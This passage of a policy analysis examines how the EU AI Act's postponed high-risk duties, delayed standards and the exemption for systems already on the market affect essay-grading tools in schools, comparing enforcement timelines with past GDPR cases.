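In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission set a new one. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives the new deadline as August 2025. Slides published by the Council of the EU give August 2026, which is more plausible because two months would hardly have been enough. By August 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk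 AI systems.

The one standard they finished, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it on 30 July and described it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. An essay-marking company can use it to organise its work, but could follow it and still sell a tool that marks second-language pupils unfairly.

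The standards that bear on fairness were still unfinished in July 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards office, lists standards in development, including those on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, bias and dataset quality. An international standard for measuring the accuracy of language-processing software, which would be directly relevant to essay marking, was also in development.

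CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures to finish standards sooner. A draft that does well in the consultation can skip the formal vote. The committee then addresses any comments in the next version, which it starts work on immediately after publication. Suppliers get a text earlier, but they may have to adapt to a second version soon after the first. The process has also been criticised for its secrecy, and on 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness.

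Makers of remote facial identification systems need an outside assessor unless they apply recognised standards in full, so late standards are a better excuse for them than for makers of grading tools, who assess themselves either way. A grading company has less legal certainty without the standards, but it can already test its tool's marks on real essays.

### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, as the European Parliament and Council amended it, the high-risk duties apply to systems on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". The one general exception is for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the designs do not change.

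The amendment moved both the cut-off and the start of the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but did not change the 2030 date. Public bodies and their suppliers therefore have 32 months after the duties begin to deal with older systems, instead of the original four years.

According to the preamble (in the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation), whether a system counts as old depends on when its first unit was sold. If a supplier lawfully sold one unit of a grading tool in November 2027, it may go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. A private school that buys the tool in 2029 would therefore get an exempt product.

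The rule's wording suits machines made in series better than cloud software, where every customer uses the same running copy and the supplier updates it.

The first is what counts as a unit. It is probably each customer's subscription, in which case one early customer could be enough to exempt a new grading feature.

The second is when an update becomes a significant change. The preamble to the original Act equates the term with a "substantial modification", broadly a change that the provider did not plan in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. An exempt system never had a conformity assessment, so there is no plan to compare an update with. If a company replaces the language model inside its essay marker, the tool may mark every essay differently. That would very likely count as a significant change, but the company could call it maintenance,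 and an authority would have to prove otherwise.

The exemption covers schools as well as suppliers, because Article 111(2) applies to everyone who operates such a system. Until the duties apply to an older grading tool, the AI Act would not require a school to oversee it, keep its logs or assess its effect on pupils' rights. Pupils would probably have no right under the Act to an explanation of a mark either. The Act's ban on inferring emotions and the GDPR both apply to older systems.

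Most municipal schools will count as public authorities, so the 2030 date should cover them. Two of the universities fined over exam monitoring, Bocconi and the Valencian International University, are private, and a product designed only for such customers could stay exempt indefinitely. If the supplier also sells the product to public universities, the supplier would have to make it comply by August 2030, and the private customers would probably benefit.

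Under the exemption, older tools do not have to be in the EU database yet, so a municipality that finds no entry cannot tell whether the supplier is exempt or in breach. It would have to ask when the first unit went on sale.

### Two years to prepare for the GDPR

The GDPR entered into force in May 2016 and began to apply in May 2018. Legislators expected organisations to use those two years to make their existing processing compliant. Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR had no exemption for software already in use.

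Schools did not use the time well. The Swedish facial recognition trial began without a proper DPIA within months of the GDPR taking effect. Three years after the GDPR took effect, Helsingør was still arguing that Chromebooks did not need one. Norway's regulator was still finding unassessed tools in 2025.

Most of the assessments in the school cases followed a regulator's question or a central body's initiative, and the preparation period seems to have prompted few. The AI Act's preparation period is longer, at 40 months, but until July 2026 schools could not be sure they would get the last 16 of those months.

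Schools may do better under the AI Act than they did under the GDPR, because municipalities will have far fewer high-risk systems than teaching tools and several countries now have central services that did not exist in 2018. Still, a school that did nothing in the GDPR's two years would not obviously do more in the three and a third years the AI Act allows.

### A complaint filed on 2 December 2027

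If a parent complained about a new essay-marking tool on the day the duties begin, an authority working at the Austrian pace of 16 months would decide in about April 2029. If an authority instead issued an order that day, and the supplier changed its terms at the Danish pace of 33 months, the change would come in about September 2030, when a pupil who was 15 at the time of the order would be almost 18.

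Other intervals from the cases give very different dates.

| What happens on 2 December 2027 | Pace | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| An authority names the fault and sets one deadline for many municipalities | Denmark's 2024 order, a little over four months | Supplier concedes in about April 2028 |
| A central buyer publishes a critical assessment of a tool few schools depend on | Copilot, nine months | Supplier reduces the worst risks by about September 2028 |
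| A parent complains | Austria, 16 months | Decision in about April 2029 |
| A parent complains | Denmark, 21 months | First decision in about September 2029 |
| An authority orders one municipality to assess its software | Denmark's 2021 order, 33 months | Supplier changes its terms in about September 2030 |
| A central buyer assesses a tool that most schools already use | Google Workspace, almost four years | Verified fix in late 2031 |

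Both Danish compliance times come from one dispute with one supplier. The 2021 order required Helsingør to write an assessment and did not mention Google's terms, so counting from that date makes Google look slower than it was. Counting from the 2024 order leaves out the years the regulator needed before it could write one that precise. An authority dealing with its first grading tool will be closer to the Danish regulator's position in 2021.

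These dates hold only for tools that are new or significantly changed. If the essay marker went on sale in November 2027 and a municipal school uses it, the authority could tell the parent that the duties do not apply until August 2030. At the Austrian pace, a complaint filed that month would lead to a decision in about December 2031. At the Danish pace, an order issued with that decision would change the supplier's terms in about May 2033.

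These contested cases are too few to establish a rate. The table counts only disputes that became public, and it is impossible to say whether this makes the average time to compliance look too long or too short. It leaves out suppliers that fix a problem after one telephone call, which would make the true average shorter. It also leaves out the many faults that never lead to a complaint, which may last as long as the product does and would make the true average longer.

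Google and Microsoft also now have experience with these disputes. Google had no processor terms for diagnostic data in 2020, but today it can offer customers the terms it drafted for the Dutch. Microsoft has been through several assessments of Copilot. Both could settle the next dispute faster, but they may not hurry, because they have also learned that years of argument lose them few school customers. Newer companies that sell only grading software lack such contracts and legal departments, and their cases could be faster or slower.

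### What the delay is good for

Supporters of the postponement can point to the standards. With an agreed method for measuring bias, suppliers can test their systems and authorities can decide whether a difference in marks is a fault. That could remove much of the argument that slowed the Danish case. If the bias and accuracy standards appear in the first half of 2027, the 16-month delay will have been of some use.

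The AI Omnibus also added Article 4a, which lets companies process specially protected data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council made it available early so that providers of high-risk systems could do this work before their duties begin. The maker of an essay-marking tool can therefore use such data now, with safeguards, to check whether the tool marks pupils with dyslexia too low.

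Some preparation in education is also under way. Spain's ANECA demanded impact assessments early, and Norway has a new support service, but neither step depended on the postponement.

The extra time may instead let schools come to depend on systems that nobody has checked. A grading tool that has been part of a classroom suite for three years could be as hard to remove as Helsingør's Chromebooks were. Some public employees in Norway and Denmark already use AI tools without approval.

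The strongest evidence for this reading is that the law's cut-off for existing systems moved with the start date. A grading tool launched in early 2027 can now qualify for the exemption, whereas under the original calendar it would have had to comply from its first sale. The postponement extended the exemption to products launched over another 16 months, and it gives suppliers a reason to launch before December 2027.

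In a joint opinion on the proposal in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor accepted that some reasons for delay were "at least partially objective", according to a summary from Romania's data protection authority. Kennedys, a law firm, reports that they also warned about the combined effect of a later start and a longer exemption. They asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. Reed Smith, another law firm, notes that the two bodies had already objected in 2021 to exempting systems already on the market. Legislators set the fixed date the two bodies wanted but postponed the transparency duties with the rest.

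The AI Omnibus also weakened the AI literacy duty, which would have done most to prepare schools. Since February 2025, the AI Act had required providers and deployers of any AI system to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to help staff develop that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. A municipality can probably comply by offering a course, even if few teachers attend.

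In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the delay from the opposite side, considering the high-risk duties excessive and the changes mostly cosmetic, and concludes that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". If that is right, suppliers will find the duties as hard to meet in December 2027 as they would have in August 2026.

The first reading is fairly convincing for suppliers, because they lacked most of the standards, but it is weak for schools. Schools' record under the GDPR gives little reason to think that time alone will lead them to list their tools or train their teachers, and the exemption removes some of the pressure to start.

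A municipality buying a grading tool before 2030 can ask when the first unit went on sale and whether the supplier relies on the exemption. It can also use the EU's model clauses to make the supplier promise by contract what the AI Act does not yet require.
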